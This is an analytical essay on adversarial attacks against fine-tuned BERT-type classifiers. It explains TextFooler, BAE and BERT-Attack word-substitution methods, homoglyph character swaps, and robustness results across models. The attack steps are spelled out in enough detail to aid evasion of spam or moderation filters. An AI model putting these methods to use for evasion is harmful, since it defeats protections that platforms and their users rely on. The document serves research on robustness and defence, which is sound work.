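# BERT-type language models and adversarial examples that people do not notice

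## BERT classifiers, adversarial examples and three meanings of "imperceptible"

BERT (Bidirectional Encoder Representations from Transformers) is a language model that researchers at Google released in October 2018. It turns a text into vectors, which are lists of numbers. Developers build classifiers that use these vectors to mark an email as spam, a comment as abusive, a news story as false or a review as favourable. An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered so that the classifier gets it wrong, although the classifier got the original right and the two inputs are alike in some stated sense. For example, somebody might change one word in a scam message so that a spam filter no longer catches it.

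BERT owes much of its accuracy to pretraining, in which it learns to predict hidden words in ordinary text. An attacker can use the same ability to find replacement words that fit a sentence. The training that made these classifiers accurate may therefore also give attackers a way to make them misclassify text without anyone noticing. How serious this concern is depends a good deal on what "without anyone noticing" means, and researchers have meant quite different things by it.

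### How a BERT classifier works

Take a one-line restaurant review: "Poor service aside, the meal was good." A sentiment classifier should label it positive.

Before BERT processes the review, a tokenizer splits it into tokens from a fixed list, which had 30,000 entries in *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018). Common words have their own tokens, so the review becomes nine tokens, counting the comma and the full stop. The tokenizer splits rarer words into pieces, so "flightless" becomes "flight" and "less", with a mark on the second piece to show that it continues a word. It also puts a special classification token in front of every text. Each token then gets a starting vector, which depends on the token and its position and has 768 numbers in the smaller version of BERT. This vector does not yet reflect the surrounding words, so it does not distinguish the meaning of "poor" in "poor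 service" from its meaning in "poor families".

The distinction comes from self-attention, the central operation of the transformer, which is the type of neural network that BERT belongs to. In each layer of the network, every token's vector yields three further vectors, a query q, a key k and a value v, through multiplication by matrices of learned weights. The layer compares the query of token i with the key of every token j and converts the results into weights that add up to one:

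a(i, j) = exp(q_i · k_j / √d) / Σ_m exp(q_i · k_m / √d)

Here d is the number of entries in each key vector, the dot is the dot product, and m runs over all the tokens in the text. The layer then multiplies each value vector by its weight a(i, j), adds up the results, and uses the sum to update the vector of token i. If "service" has a large weight in the update of "poor", the new vector for "poor" reflects bad quality more than lack of money. The smaller BERT runs twelve such comparisons in parallel in each of its twelve layers and has about 110 million adjustable parameters; the larger has 24 layers and 340 million parameters. In BERT, every token can draw on the words on both sides of it, whereas in the GPT family of models a token draws only on what comes before it.

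Because each vector depends on its neighbours, replacing a single word can shift the vectors of all the others, including the classification token's.

The weights come from pre-training on raw text, for which Devlin and colleagues used about 3.3 billion words of books and English Wikipedia. Their procedure hides 15% of the tokens, chosen at random, and trains the model to predict them from the rest. A model trained this way is called a masked language model. With "good" hidden, the review reads "Poor service aside, the meal was ___", and the model assigns a probability to each of the 30,000 tokens that could fill the gap. Training adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token the writer used. "Good", "excellent" and "fine" all fit the gap, but so do "bad", "cold" and "late", because people write those sentences too. The training does not require the predicted word to mean the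 same as the hidden one.

There is a wrinkle in the procedure. Of the tokens it picks, it covers only 80% with a mask. It swaps 10% for a random token, so that "my dog is hairy" might turn into "my dog is apple", and leaves 10% as they were. Devlin and colleagues did this because the mask never appears once the model is at work on real texts. A useful side effect is that the model cannot tell which tokens it will have to predict, and so has to keep a context-dependent vector for every one. (The original BERT also learned to judge whether one passage follows another, a task that RoBERTa, a retrained version from 2019, dropped.)

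Fine-tuning turns the pre-trained model into a classifier. The developer adds one layer that acts on c, the final vector of the classification token. This layer is a matrix W with a row for each class. The class probabilities are softmax(Wc), where the softmax function turns any list of numbers into positive numbers that add up to one. For a classifier with two classes and vectors of 768 numbers, W contains 1,536 new weights. The developer then trains the whole network, including the pre-trained weights, on labelled examples. For BERT's original tests, this took three passes through the data and at most an hour on a cloud processor. After fine-tuning on about 67,000 labelled phrases from film reviews, the smaller model classified 93.5% of the test sentences correctly. The method has barely changed since. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes it in the same terms, with spam detection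 and sentiment analysis as the typical uses.

### Which models are in use in 2026

Here, a BERT-type model is a transformer encoder (a network that turns text into vectors, with attention in both directions) pre-trained to predict masked words. The definition includes RoBERTa; DistilBERT, a smaller and faster copy of BERT; the first versions of DeBERTa, which handle word order differently; and ModernBERT, a 2024 redesign that accepts much longer texts.

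Chatbots have not displaced BERT-type encoders. Shtopko, Stepanov and colleagues, in their November 2026 paper *ModernELECTRA*, call them "the workhorse of production NLP" (natural language processing). They build encoders and so have a stake in the claim, but download figures support it. Hugging Face is the main public site for sharing models, and its *BERT community* page lists 41.8 million downloads for the standard English BERT. The software firm Cloudsmith reported 40.1 million for a single month in January 2026. Across the fifty most downloaded publishers on the site, text encoders made up more than 45% of downloads and text-generating decoders 9.5%, according to *Model statistics of the 50 most downloaded entities on Hugging Face* (2025). Downloads overstate deployment because automated systems fetch the same file repeatedly, but such high numbers would be unlikely if encoders had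 fallen out of use.

The reason is mostly money and speed. Valdes Gonzalez (2026), in *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification*, compared fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT with two prompted chatbot models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on four standard classification tasks. The encoders matched and often beat the chatbots, at between a tenth and a hundredth of the cost and delay. Newer chatbots now exist, so the accuracy comparison may have changed. Some evidence also suggests that the encoder design itself suits classification. *NeoMME* (2026) reports that in Ettin, a family of encoders and decoders with matching shapes and the same training data, the encoders were better at classification and the decoders were better at generating text.

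DeBERTaV3, a popular model closely related to the BERT-type models, learned to detect replaced tokens rather than predict masked words. During its training, a small masked language model replaced some of the tokens, and DeBERTaV3 learned to tell, for every token, whether it was the original. A defender wants a model that does nearly the same thing, which is to spot words that an attacker has substituted. DeBERTaV3 is also stronger than RoBERTa and BERT at comparable size, on the figures that Shtopko and colleagues cite, with an average of 88.1 on the GLUE set of language tests against 86.4 for RoBERTa and 84.7 for BERT.

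### What counts as an adversarial example

Let f be the classifier, x the original text, y its correct label and x′ the altered text. Then x′ is an adversarial example if three conditions hold:

- f(x) = y
- f(x′) ≠ f(x)
- sim(x, x′) ≥ t

The function sim measures how similar the two texts are, and t is a threshold that the researcher chooses. Morris (2020) gives nearly the same definition in *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples*. A program can verify the first two conditions by running the classifier. The third condition is the problem because it depends on an unstated assumption that y is still the correct label for any text similar enough to x. If that assumption is false, the classifier may have been right to change its answer.

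Researchers report the results of an attack in two easily confused ways. *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?*, from the documentation of TextAttack, an open-source library for running attacks, gives an example with 200 film reviews. The classifier got 43 of them wrong before the attack, so the program tried to alter only the other 157 and succeeded with 128. The attack success rate is 128 out of 157, or 81.5%. The after-attack accuracy is the share of all 200 reviews that the classifier still got right after the attack, which is 29 out of 200, or 14.5%, down from 78.5%. A classifier can therefore have a low after-attack accuracy because it was already poor, without being especially easy to attack.

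The idea came from work on images, which showed in 2013 that a small, well-chosen disturbance could make a classifier misclassify an image. In an example from TextAttack's documentation, adding noise too faint to see makes a classifier mistake a photograph of a pig for an airliner.

Images are well suited to this because a pixel can change by a tiny amount. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 brightness values. An attacker who knows the network can calculate its gradient, which shows whether raising or lowering each value makes the correct answer less probable. Shifting every value slightly in that direction makes no visible difference to the image, but the small effects add up inside the network. The similarity condition is also simple, because it only requires that no pixel change by more than a fixed amount. Raina and Gales (2023), in *Sample Attackability in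 Natural Language Adversarial Attacks*, regard such pixel distances as a good stand-in for what people can perceive.

Words are discrete, so an attacker cannot change "good" by a small amount. The attacker can compute a gradient for its vector, but the gradient points towards a spot in the vector space where there is usually no word, so the attacker has to search among whole words. The review about the meal has nine tokens. With 30,000 tokens available at each position, there are about 270,000 ways to replace one token and some 32 billion ways to replace two. Nearly all of them give nonsense, so a masked language model is very useful as a source of plausible candidates.

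The other difficulty is that readers can see every replaced word. TextAttack notes that two texts cannot be truly indistinguishable without being the same. This is true of words but not quite true of characters, since a computer can store two different characters that look identical on the screen.

### What the attacker can find out

The difficulty of the search depends on what the attacker learns from the classifier. With white-box access, the attacker has the network's weights and can compute gradients. With score access, the attacker can only submit texts and see the class probabilities. As an invented example, suppose the probability of "positive" for the review falls from 0.95 to 0.60 when the attacker deletes "good", but hardly changes when the attacker deletes "aside". The attacker then knows to work on "good" and can check how much each replacement lowers the probability. With label-only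 access, the attacker sees only "positive" or "negative", and so cannot tell an attempt that almost changes the label from one that has little effect.

Published attacks often assume that the attacker can see the classifier's scores, but whether that is realistic depends on what the operator reveals. Valdes Gonzalez points out that fine-tuned encoders routinely produce class probabilities, whereas paid chatbot services typically return only an answer or a rough substitute for a probability. However, those probabilities are available to the encoder's operator, and attackers may not see them. Spammers, for example, do not normally see the score a spam filter gives their messages.

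An attacker can also download the publicly available pre-trained BERT and use it as often as they like to write substitutes, but the company's fine-tuned classifier and its private training data usually stay on the company's own machines.

### Three meanings of "imperceptible"

Morris said in 2020 that the field had no agreed meaning for "imperceptible" in text. TextAttack's documentation sorts attacks by whether the altered text looks like the original or means the same thing. A third, separate meaning could be that readers find nothing suspicious in the altered text.

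To test whether two texts look the same, researchers can show people both side by side and ask them to spot a difference. Testing whether the texts mean the same thing also requires a comparison, but researchers often use a weaker test called validity, which is whether people still give the altered text its original label. Suspicion concerns only the altered text, because a content moderator or email recipient never sees the original. Researchers can measure it as a suspicion rate, the share of texts that readers think a computer has altered.

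The three come apart on quite simple cases. Here is what happens to the review under four changes.

| Change | Looks the same | Means the same | Arouses no suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| "good" becomes "bad" | no | no | yes |
| "poor" becomes "broke" | no | only by the dictionary | no |
| Latin "a" in "meal" becomes Cyrillic "а" | yes | yes | yes |
| "good" becomes "tasty" | no | nearly | yes |

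"Poor service aside, the meal was bad" is flawless English, and readers would notice nothing odd about it. But it is a negative review, so a classifier that switches to "negative" is correct, and the switch should not count as a successful attack. "Broke service aside, the meal was good" keeps the verdict on the meal, and a reader can work that out, but no one would write it. The substitution can arise because a thesaurus can list "broke" under "poor", in the sense of having no money. The Cyrillic letter makes no visible difference, so people can find the change only by inspecting the stored characters.

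An attacker generally needs the text both to keep its meaning and to read naturally. Evading a filter doesn't help a spammer if the message has lost its meaning, and the text has to read naturally for people to act on it or a moderator to approve it. "Tasty" meets both requirements. An attack with look-alike characters does too, because the reader sees no change. Looking the same is therefore sufficient for the attacker, but not necessary. When a paper describes its adversarial examples as imperceptible, readers have to check which of these properties its experiment tested, because often a computer program checked something else.

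### How programs measure sameness

An attack may test hundreds of altered versions of a single sentence, and asking people about each one costs too much. Attacks therefore rely on numbers that a computer can calculate, four of which are common.

Edit distance, also called Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into another. It ignores meaning. "Good" is three edits away from "bad", four from "fine" and one from "food", so by this measure "food" is the best of the three substitutes for "good" in "the meal was good".

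A second measure compares word vectors. Each word has one fixed vector, which a program has learned from the words that appear near it in a large body of text. The score is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, u · v / (|u| |v|), which equals 1 when they point the same way. Opposites tend to appear near similar words, so "good" and "bad" can score high. The score also doesn't depend on the sentence. "Poor" has the same vector whether it describes a family or a waiter, which is how the measure accepts "broke service" as a replacement for "poor service".

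The sentence similarity score applies the same cosine to vectors for whole sentences, usually from Google's Universal Sentence Encoder. It takes context into account, but changing one decisive word can have little effect on the score if the other words stay the same, especially in longer texts. In an example from Morris, changing "Two men are sitting down" to "Two women are standing down" left a score of 0.93. In a film review, "please", "love" and "young" became "displease", "hate" and "old", and the score was still 0.92. By comparison, an altered review that kept its meaning scored 0.96. Morris calls cases like the first two "second-order adversarial examples" because the mistake is in the similarity model, not the classifier. How well these scores agree with human readers in general is discussed with the experiments on readers.

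Perplexity measures fluency. A language model assigns a probability to each word of a text given the words before it, and perplexity is the exponential of the average negative logarithm of those probabilities, so predictable text has low perplexity. Some attacks use a simpler, related measure. Morris rejected any replacement whose log-probability under the language model GPT-2 was more than 2.0 below that of the original word, so a replacement could be at most about seven times less likely than the original. Such a check should catch "broke service". But perplexity does not compare the new text with the original, so it would not flag a change from "the meal was good" to "the meal was bad", which is just as fluent.

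In practice, attacks combine several conditions. Raina and Gales distinguish rules about which replacements an attack may try, such as allowing only synonyms and leaving words like "the" unchanged, from a limit on the distance between the finished text and the original. These rules and limits vary between attacks. Raina and Gales trained a program to predict which texts are easy to attack. It worked for a classifier not used in its training but failed when they switched to another attack method, because there was little overlap between the texts vulnerable to each method. They attribute this to inconsistent definitions of imperceptibility. Success rates from two papers are therefore comparable only if the similarity conditions match.

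### The case that pre-training makes the threat worse

The worry about BERT-type models now takes the form of an argument with five premises:

1. Fine-tuned BERT classifiers often change their answer when someone makes a small change to the text.
2. A masked language model can write substitute words that fit the sentence.
3. Readers do not notice the substitutes.
4. Automatic checks miss them as well.
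5. An attacker can exploit this against a deployed service, with the access that such services really give.

If all five are true, then pre-training by masked-word prediction has made text classifiers easier to deceive without detection.

The premises must all be true of the same text. The attacker needs a single altered text that changes the classifier's answer without the reader noticing the alteration, keeps its meaning and passes whatever checks the service runs. An attack success rate of 90% establishes the first premise but does not measure how many of the successful texts also satisfy the third and fourth.

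"Worse" also implies a comparison with earlier text classifiers, which were already easy to mislead. In TextAttack's example, an attack that made small spelling changes and used no language model reduced a film-review classifier's accuracy to 14.5%. That classifier was an LSTM, an older kind of network with no masked-word pre-training. The first premise could therefore be entirely true without being evidence about pre-training, unless BERT classifiers turn out to be more fragile than their predecessors. The argument depends mostly on the second premise, and on whether the words a masked language model proposes are harder to notice than those from a thesaurus.

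Invisible and look-alike characters are a separate case. An attacker who swaps a Latin letter for a Cyrillic one may well satisfy the first, third and fifth premises, and may do so more easily than one who replaces words. But the swap doesn't require a language model. If it works, deployed classifiers have a serious problem that masked-word pre-training did not cause.

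## Why a fine-tuned BERT classifier changes its answer

The usual test of the first premise is TextFooler, an attack that replaces words with near-synonyms. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced it the year after BERT's release and tested it on BERT and several older networks. TextFooler takes its substitutes from a fixed table and does not use a masked language model, so it is the baseline for judging whether BERT's own word predictions help an attacker further.

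### How TextFooler works

TextFooler needs score access. It first deletes each word in turn and records how far the probability of the correct label falls. The importance of a word w is

I(w) = F_y(x) − F_y(x without w)

where F_y is the probability of the correct label y. In the restaurant review, where deleting "good" lowered the probability from 0.95 to 0.60, "good" has an importance of 0.35. When a deletion is enough to change the label by itself, the formula also adds the rise in the new label's probability, which pushes the word further up the ranking. The attack then removes words like "the" and "when" from the list, because replacing them tends to spoil the grammar.

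It then works down the list, doing the following for each word:

1. It looks up the word's nearest neighbours in a table of word vectors, taking at most 50 and only those with a cosine of at least 0.7. The makers of this table adjusted the vectors to bring synonyms together, so "bad" is less likely to turn up as a neighbour of "good" than in an ordinary table.
2. It discards neighbours that are a different part of speech.
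3. It puts each remaining candidate into the text and discards those that bring the sentence similarity score below a threshold.
4. It submits the surviving versions to the classifier. If any of them changes the label, the attack picks the one with the highest similarity score and stops. Otherwise it keeps the replacement that lowers the correct label's probability the most and goes on to the next word.

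If the table lists "broke" as a synonym for "poor", only the similarity score can keep it out of "poor service", because both words are adjectives and the swap passes a part-of-speech check. Jin and colleagues found this kind of mistake in their own output, where replacing "shows" with "testify" produced a man who "testify the ransom money" to another man.

### What it does to BERT

Jin and colleagues tested their attack on 1,000 test texts from each of five datasets. For comparison, they also attacked a word-LSTM, which processes a text one word at a time, and a word-CNN, which processes runs of three to five words.

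| Texts | BERT before | BERT after | Words changed (BERT) | Word-LSTM after | Word-CNN after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR (one-sentence film reviews) | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% | 3.1% | 2.8% |
| IMDB (long film reviews) | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 97.0% | 6.6% | 13.9% | 2.1% | 1.1% |
| AG News (news topics) | 94.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% | 3.8% | 1.5% |
| Fake news | 97.8% | 19.3% | 11.7% | 16.4% | 15.9% |

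BERT's after-attack accuracy was below 20% on all five datasets. It is more debatable whether the changes were small. The attack changed about three words in a one-sentence film review and 13 in a long one, but nine or ten in a 43-word news item, which is a lot. It also needed many queries, from 166 for a short film review to 4,403 for an article in the fake-news set.

Sometimes the classifier is right to change its answer, because the attack has changed the correct label. In textual entailment, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. "A kid is running" follows from "a kid with red hat is running", but if the attack changes "a kid is running" to "a girl is running", it no longer follows. In *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 relabel texts altered by TextFooler and four other attacks. On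 AG News, the correct label had changed in 11% to 32% of cases, depending on the attack and the model. On MultiNLI, an entailment dataset, the average was about 40% for three of the five attacks. These figures are rough, because GPT-4 gets an estimated 10% to 20% of the labels wrong. But even if a third of BERT's changed answers on AG News were correct, TextFooler would still have misled it on more than half of the texts.

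I think that is enough to accept the first premise for an attacker with score access and plenty of queries.

### BERT against older networks

In Jin and colleagues' experiment, BERT resisted the attack better than both older networks on all five datasets, and the attack had to change a larger share of the words in a text to fool it. One would expect the opposite if pre-training made classifiers more fragile.

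Garg and Ramakrishnan (2020) made a second comparison in *BAE*, where they ran TextFooler as a baseline for their own attack, which takes its substitute words from BERT. On the MR film reviews, TextFooler cut BERT's accuracy from 85.28% to 30.74%, the word-LSTM's from 81.16% to 25.49% and the word-CNN's from 76.66% to 21.18%, so BERT again kept the highest accuracy. They conclude that BERT is more robust than the other two classifiers, possibly because of its size and pre-training.

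Their other datasets support that conclusion less well. The table gives the attack success rate, calculated from the reported accuracies before and after TextFooler.

| Texts | Word-LSTM | Word-CNN | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MR (film reviews) | 69% | 72% | 64% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 76% | 62% | 62% |
| Subj (subjective or objective) | 36% | 35% | 28% |
| TREC (types of question) | 53% | 49% | 56% |
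| Yelp (business reviews) | 67% | 58% | 72% |
| Amazon (product reviews) | 65% | 49% | 69% |
| MPQA (opinions) | 46% | 45% | 60% |

BERT's answers were the hardest to change on MR and Subj, as hard to change as the word-CNN's on IMDB, and the easiest to change on the other four datasets. The Yelp result contradicts Jin and colleagues, who found BERT the most robust of the three models there. One possible reason is small test sets, since the Yelp, Amazon and IMDB accuracies are all whole percentages, which suggests about a hundred texts in each. Another is that Garg and Ramakrishnan required a sentence similarity score of at least 0.8. Their altered MR reviews averaged 0.90 for BERT, against 0.65 in Jin and colleagues' experiment. This difference probably explains much of the gap in BERT's after-attack accuracy on MR, which was 30.7% in Garg and Ramakrishnan's experiment and 11.5% in Jin and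 colleagues'.

Pre-training seems to have given some protection on film reviews, but the evidence elsewhere is mixed. Together, these results do not adequately support the claim that pre-training makes classifiers more fragile.

Neither comparison isolates the effect of masked-word pre-training. BERT is far larger than the older networks and has a different design. The older networks also didn't start from nothing, because Jin and colleagues gave them word vectors that other researchers had trained on six billion words. A clean experiment would be to train the same transformer on the task twice, once from pre-trained weights and once from random weights, and attack both versions.

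Comparing BERT with GPT-2, a transformer of about the same size that learned to predict the next word instead of hidden ones, gives a partial test of whether masked-word prediction makes BERT vulnerable. In *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning*, Turbal, Mazur and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned both, along with RoBERTa and several larger models, to recognise hate speech, political bias and gender bias. They then attacked the models with TextFooler and with A2T, a faster attack that uses gradients. Averaged over the three tasks, the attacks' success rate was 47% against BERT, 44% against GPT-2 and 41% against RoBERTa. BERT and RoBERTa both learned from hidden words, but their rates differ more from each other than either does from GPT-2's, so masked-word prediction does not seem to be the source of the vulnerability.

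Turbal and colleagues found that classifiers usually became more fragile when they were trained on 12,000 labelled texts from one task before being fine-tuned on 600 texts from another. The extra stage raised the attacks' success rate in 92% of the runs with BERT and in every run with RoBERTa. For BERT on gender bias, the rate rose from 44% to 56%, although accuracy on unaltered texts improved slightly. But the extra stage used labelled examples, so the result is evidence against one way of fine-tuning and only weak evidence about pre-training.

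### Reliance on a few words

Replacing a word with a near-synonym can change the classifier's answer. The simplest explanation is that the decision depends on a handful of cue words, which the attack finds and replaces.

In a control experiment, Jin and colleagues ran TextFooler on BERT with the same share of words changed but chose the words at random. BERT's accuracy on the MR reviews after this attack was 68.3%, compared with 11.5% when TextFooler ranked the words by importance. On AG News, it was 80.8% with random words and 12.5% with ranked words. BERT's answer therefore depends heavily on a few words, and most others can change without much effect.

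"Good" decides the verdict on the meal for a human reader too, so this doesn't yet show that anything is wrong. The classifier's mistake is that it doesn't treat "tasty" as expressing the same verdict. Fine-tuning may have tied the label to particular words that happened to occur with it in the training data. For example, in SNLI, an entailment dataset built from image captions, sentences containing "animal" or "outdoors" tend to be labelled "entailment", whatever the other sentence says.

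If cue words in the training data fully explained why BERT changes its answer, different networks trained on the same data should rely on the same words, and a text altered to mislead one network should mislead the others. Jin and colleagues also tested this. On SNLI, BERT misclassified 32% and 41% of the texts altered to mislead the two older networks, compared with its ordinary error rate of 11%. On IMDB, it misclassified only 10% and 12% of such texts, close to its ordinary error rate of 9%. Shared cue words are a good explanation for short entailment sentences, but the weaknesses on long reviews seem to be mostly specific to each network.

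### Word order and "word salad"

If a classifier relies on a few words, its answer should also change little when the words are reordered. Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar (2021), in *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad*, tested this by damaging sentences in nine ways and checking whether RoBERTa classifiers still gave the same answer. Some methods kept every word but changed the order, for example by sorting the words alphabetically or shuffling them so that no two neighbouring words stayed together. Others deleted or replaced the half of the tokens that mattered least to the classifier. For each method, crowd workers judged between 80% and 100% of the damaged sentences meaningless, compared with 8% of the original sentences.

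RoBERTa usually gave a shuffled sentence the same label as the original. The labels matched 84.8% of the time on sentiment sentences, where guessing would give 50%, and 79.4% of the time on MultiNLI, where there are three possible labels and guessing would give 33.3%. Its average confidence on the shuffled sentiment sentences was 99.1%, only slightly below the 99.75% on intact ones. People who tried the entailment task on shuffled text got 35% right, close to guessing, compared with 77% on the originals.

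The researchers then reversed the experiment by fine-tuning RoBERTa only on shuffled sentences. It classified 91.97% of intact sentiment sentences correctly, only about two points below a classifier trained on intact sentences.

The restaurant reviews "Poor service aside, the meal was good" and "Good service aside, the meal was poor" contain the same words but reach opposite verdicts, so a classifier that ignored word order entirely would get one of them wrong. RoBERTa does use some word order, but sentences like these must be rare in the sentiment data, because otherwise training on shuffled text would have reduced accuracy more. The sentiment result is also weaker evidence against the model than it looks, because a person can often guess the verdict from a jumble containing "dull" and "tedious". The human comparison covered only entailment, where order matters more.

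In these experiments, the classifier keeps its answer even when shuffling makes the text incoherent, which is the opposite of its failure under TextFooler, where a slight change flips the answer. Reliance on a few cue words would produce both failures, since shuffling keeps those words in the text and TextFooler removes them. Insensitivity to word order does not flip any labels by itself, but it allows the attack to succeed with clumsy sentences because the classifier doesn't react to bad grammar.

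Pre-training does not seem to be the cause here either. Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar measured how often models kept their answer on wrecked MultiNLI sentences, where a lower figure is better. The figure was 67.1% for BERT, 71.7% for RoBERTa and 73.5% for ESIM, an LSTM-based network with pre-trained word vectors but no pre-trained language model. Ordinary fine-tuning does not teach a classifier to recognise wrecked sentences, but BERT-type models can learn to do so. When the researchers added an "invalid" label to the fine-tuning data, RoBERTa recognised 96% of wrecked sentiment sentences and lost little more than a point of accuracy on intact ones.

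### Unfamiliar text

Another explanation is that altered texts are unlike anything in the fine-tuning data. Garg and Ramakrishnan give an example in which TextFooler turned "This film offers many delights and surprises" into "This flick citations disparate revel and surprises". Reviewers don't write like that, so BERT wasn't fine-tuned on such sentences.

Altered texts do seem to have something recognisable in common. In the 2023 study, Gupta and colleagues trained a separate BERT classifier to tell TextFooler's output from real text. It also caught 40% to 84% of the MultiNLI texts altered by attacks it had not seen, except for those that used BERT's own substitutes. (With this detector in place, and with changed labels no longer counting as successes, TextFooler's success rate against the largest GPT-2 on MultiNLI fell from 94.9% to 6%.)

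But unfamiliarity alone does not lower accuracy that much. In the control experiment, which replaced randomly chosen words, BERT lost 18 points on the MR reviews instead of 75, even though TextFooler drew its substitutes from the same table and the results were presumably just as odd. The 2023 study also found that many classifiers stay accurate on ordinary text from an unfamiliar source. In 14 pairings of training and test data, at least one model scored above 90% on familiar text and lost no more than three points on the new kind. Adding TextFooler's output to the training data raised BERT's after-attack accuracy on MR only from 11.5% to 18.7%, whereas training on such text should have fixed the problem if unfamiliarity were the main cause.

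### The geometry of the vectors

The last explanation looks at the vectors themselves. With two classes, the classifier's last layer has two rows of weights, w₁ for "positive" and w₂ for "negative", and the answer is "positive" when (w₁ − w₂) · c is above zero, c being the classification token's final vector. If a replacement moves c by an amount Δ, the answer changes when

(w₁ − w₂) · (c + Δ) < 0

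Only the part of Δ along w₁ − w₂ affects the label. A synonym that moves c a short distance may still flip the label if most of the movement is in that direction, while a much larger movement perpendicular to it has no effect. An attack that tries dozens of synonyms for each word is in effect a search for those that move c toward the other label.

In its simplest form, this predicts that the classifier's answer is easiest to change for texts nearest the boundary, where it is least confident. Raina and Gales tested this on BERT and three similar models and found that confidence was a poorer guide than their trained predictor, which uses the text's whole vector. The ease of changing the answer seems to depend on how far a replacement can move c as well as how close c was to the boundary at the start.

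The geometric account fits the weak transfer on IMDB, since each network ends up with its own vectors and its own boundary. It also suggests a remedy. *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* (2025) proposes removing principal components, the directions in which the vectors vary most, and tests this against TextFooler and two other attacks. But the geometric account rules out very little. Every flip, even one caused by a cue word, must involve c crossing the boundary, so the account describes the mechanism more than it competes with the other accounts.

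I think a fine-tuned BERT classifier changes its answer on short entailment sentences mostly because it relies on cue words. Quirks of the individual network seem to matter more on long reviews, and unfamiliar wording seems to make both problems worse. An experiment could separate these causes further by restricting the attack to substitutes that are as common in the fine-tuning data as the words they replace. After-attack accuracy should rise sharply if unfamiliarity matters a lot, but barely change if the main problem is the classifier's dependence on particular words.

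### Larger and newer models

Results conflict on whether models larger than BERT are less vulnerable to adversarial examples that people do not notice.

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *From Adversarial Arms Race to Model-centric Evaluation*, found the larger RoBERTa more robust than the smaller one on sentiment sentences under all eight kinds of change they tried, including synonyms. They suggest that larger models depend less on accidental patterns in the training data, or are already more accurate before the text is changed. Turbal and colleagues, however, found almost no difference between sizes. Averaged over their three tasks, attacks succeeded about 41% of the time on both sizes of RoBERTa, 49% on the larger BERT and 47% on the smaller BERT.

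Much larger models are not consistently more robust as they grow. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Large Language Models*, used gradients to choose replacement words and attacked three families of models with up to 13 billion parameters. On IMDB, the attack's success rate against T5, which combines an encoder with a decoder, was 85% for the smallest version, 95% for the next and 66% for the largest. On short sentiment sentences, the middle-sized T5 was the most vulnerable. The attack succeeded far less often against OPT, a family of decoders, with IMDB rates of 23% for the smallest version and 15% for the largest.

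In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) tested the widest range of model sizes, fine-tuning decoders with 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters as classifiers. Their attacks added a string of tokens to the end of the text, a cruder change than swapping synonyms. On IMDB, the attacks' success rate fell from almost 100% for the smallest Pythia model to under 20% for the largest. On spam, however, a Pythia model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to mislead than one with 124 million. Developers therefore can't rely on a larger model being more robust, although size helps on some tasks.

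The kind of model matters too, though not consistently. *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms* (2025) compares ways of searching for the words to change. On Yelp reviews, the success rates were 95% to 98% against DeBERTa, 97% to 98% against DistilBERT and 96% to 97% against GPT-2. T5 was the hardest to mislead, at 69% to 76%, but it was the easiest in Yang and colleagues' IMDB experiment. A ranking of models under one attack evidently doesn't carry over to another. DeBERTa classified 99% of the reviews correctly before the attack, so a more accurate encoder need not be more robust.

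There is less evidence about the robustness of ModernBERT, a 2024 encoder. *ModernBERT or DeBERTaV3?* (2025) compares the two on ordinary benchmarks and finds that ModernBERT's main advantages are speed and handling long texts, while DeBERTaV3 is still more accurate. These results give no particular reason to expect ModernBERT to be more robust. The closest thing to a direct measurement is in *Modeling the Attack* (2025), which tests a ModernBERT detector of AI-written text that was fine-tuned with altered examples in its training data. When set to wrongly flag only 1% of human-written texts, the detector caught 53% of AI-written texts under a mixture of word-level changes and about 51% under paraphrasing. It still missed almost half of the AI-written texts despite this training, though the task and attacks are too different from TextFooler's for a comparison with the original BERT.

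## Substitute words written by a masked language model

TextFooler's table lists the same neighbours for a word in every sentence. In 2020, three research groups each replaced the table with a masked language model, which suggests words based on the rest of the sentence. Their attacks, BERT-Attack, BAE and CLARE, provide most of the evidence on the second premise, that such a model can write substitutes that fit.

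### One review, two sources of words

Garg and Ramakrishnan published the changes that TextFooler and BAE each made to a positive review, "Our server was great and we had perfect service". TextFooler changed it to "Our server was tremendous and we assumed faultless services". Most of these substitutions are defensible word by word. "Tremendous" can mean great, "faultless" means perfect, and the table evidently places "assumed" near "had". But "assumed" does not make sense with "services" in a restaurant review, and a table of single words cannot rule out such combinations.

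BAE hides a word and uses BERT to fill the gap. When "great" is hidden in "Our server was great and we had perfect service", BERT gives high probabilities to words that people write in that position, mostly adjectives for a waiter. BAE changed the sentence to "Our server was decent and we had outstanding service". A customer might well post that, but the classifier switched to "negative". However, "decent" is fainter praise than "great". BERT filled the gap without "great" in its input, so it could not match the replacement to that word's strength.

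The error can be much worse when BERT suggests an opposite, such as "bad" for "good".

### How BERT-Attack works

Li, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *BERT-ATTACK*, used BERT to attack classifiers that developers had fine-tuned from BERT. Their attack needs score access, and it begins, like TextFooler, by ranking the words. The importance of a word w is

I(w) = o_y(x) − o_y(x with w masked)

Here o_y is the logit of the correct label y, its score from the classifier's last layer before softmax turns it into a probability. TextFooler instead deletes the word and compares probabilities. Logits can be more informative when the classifier is very confident, because a probability of 0.999 barely changes even if the logit drops noticeably.

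The attack keeps only a fixed share of the words, those at the top of the ranking. It then proceeds as follows:

1. It runs the original, pre-trained BERT once on the whole text, with nothing masked, and records the K most probable tokens at every position.
2. For the most important word, it discards candidates such as "the" and "of". On sentiment tasks it also uses a synonym dictionary to discard antonyms, because BERT's predictions do not separate "good" from "bad".
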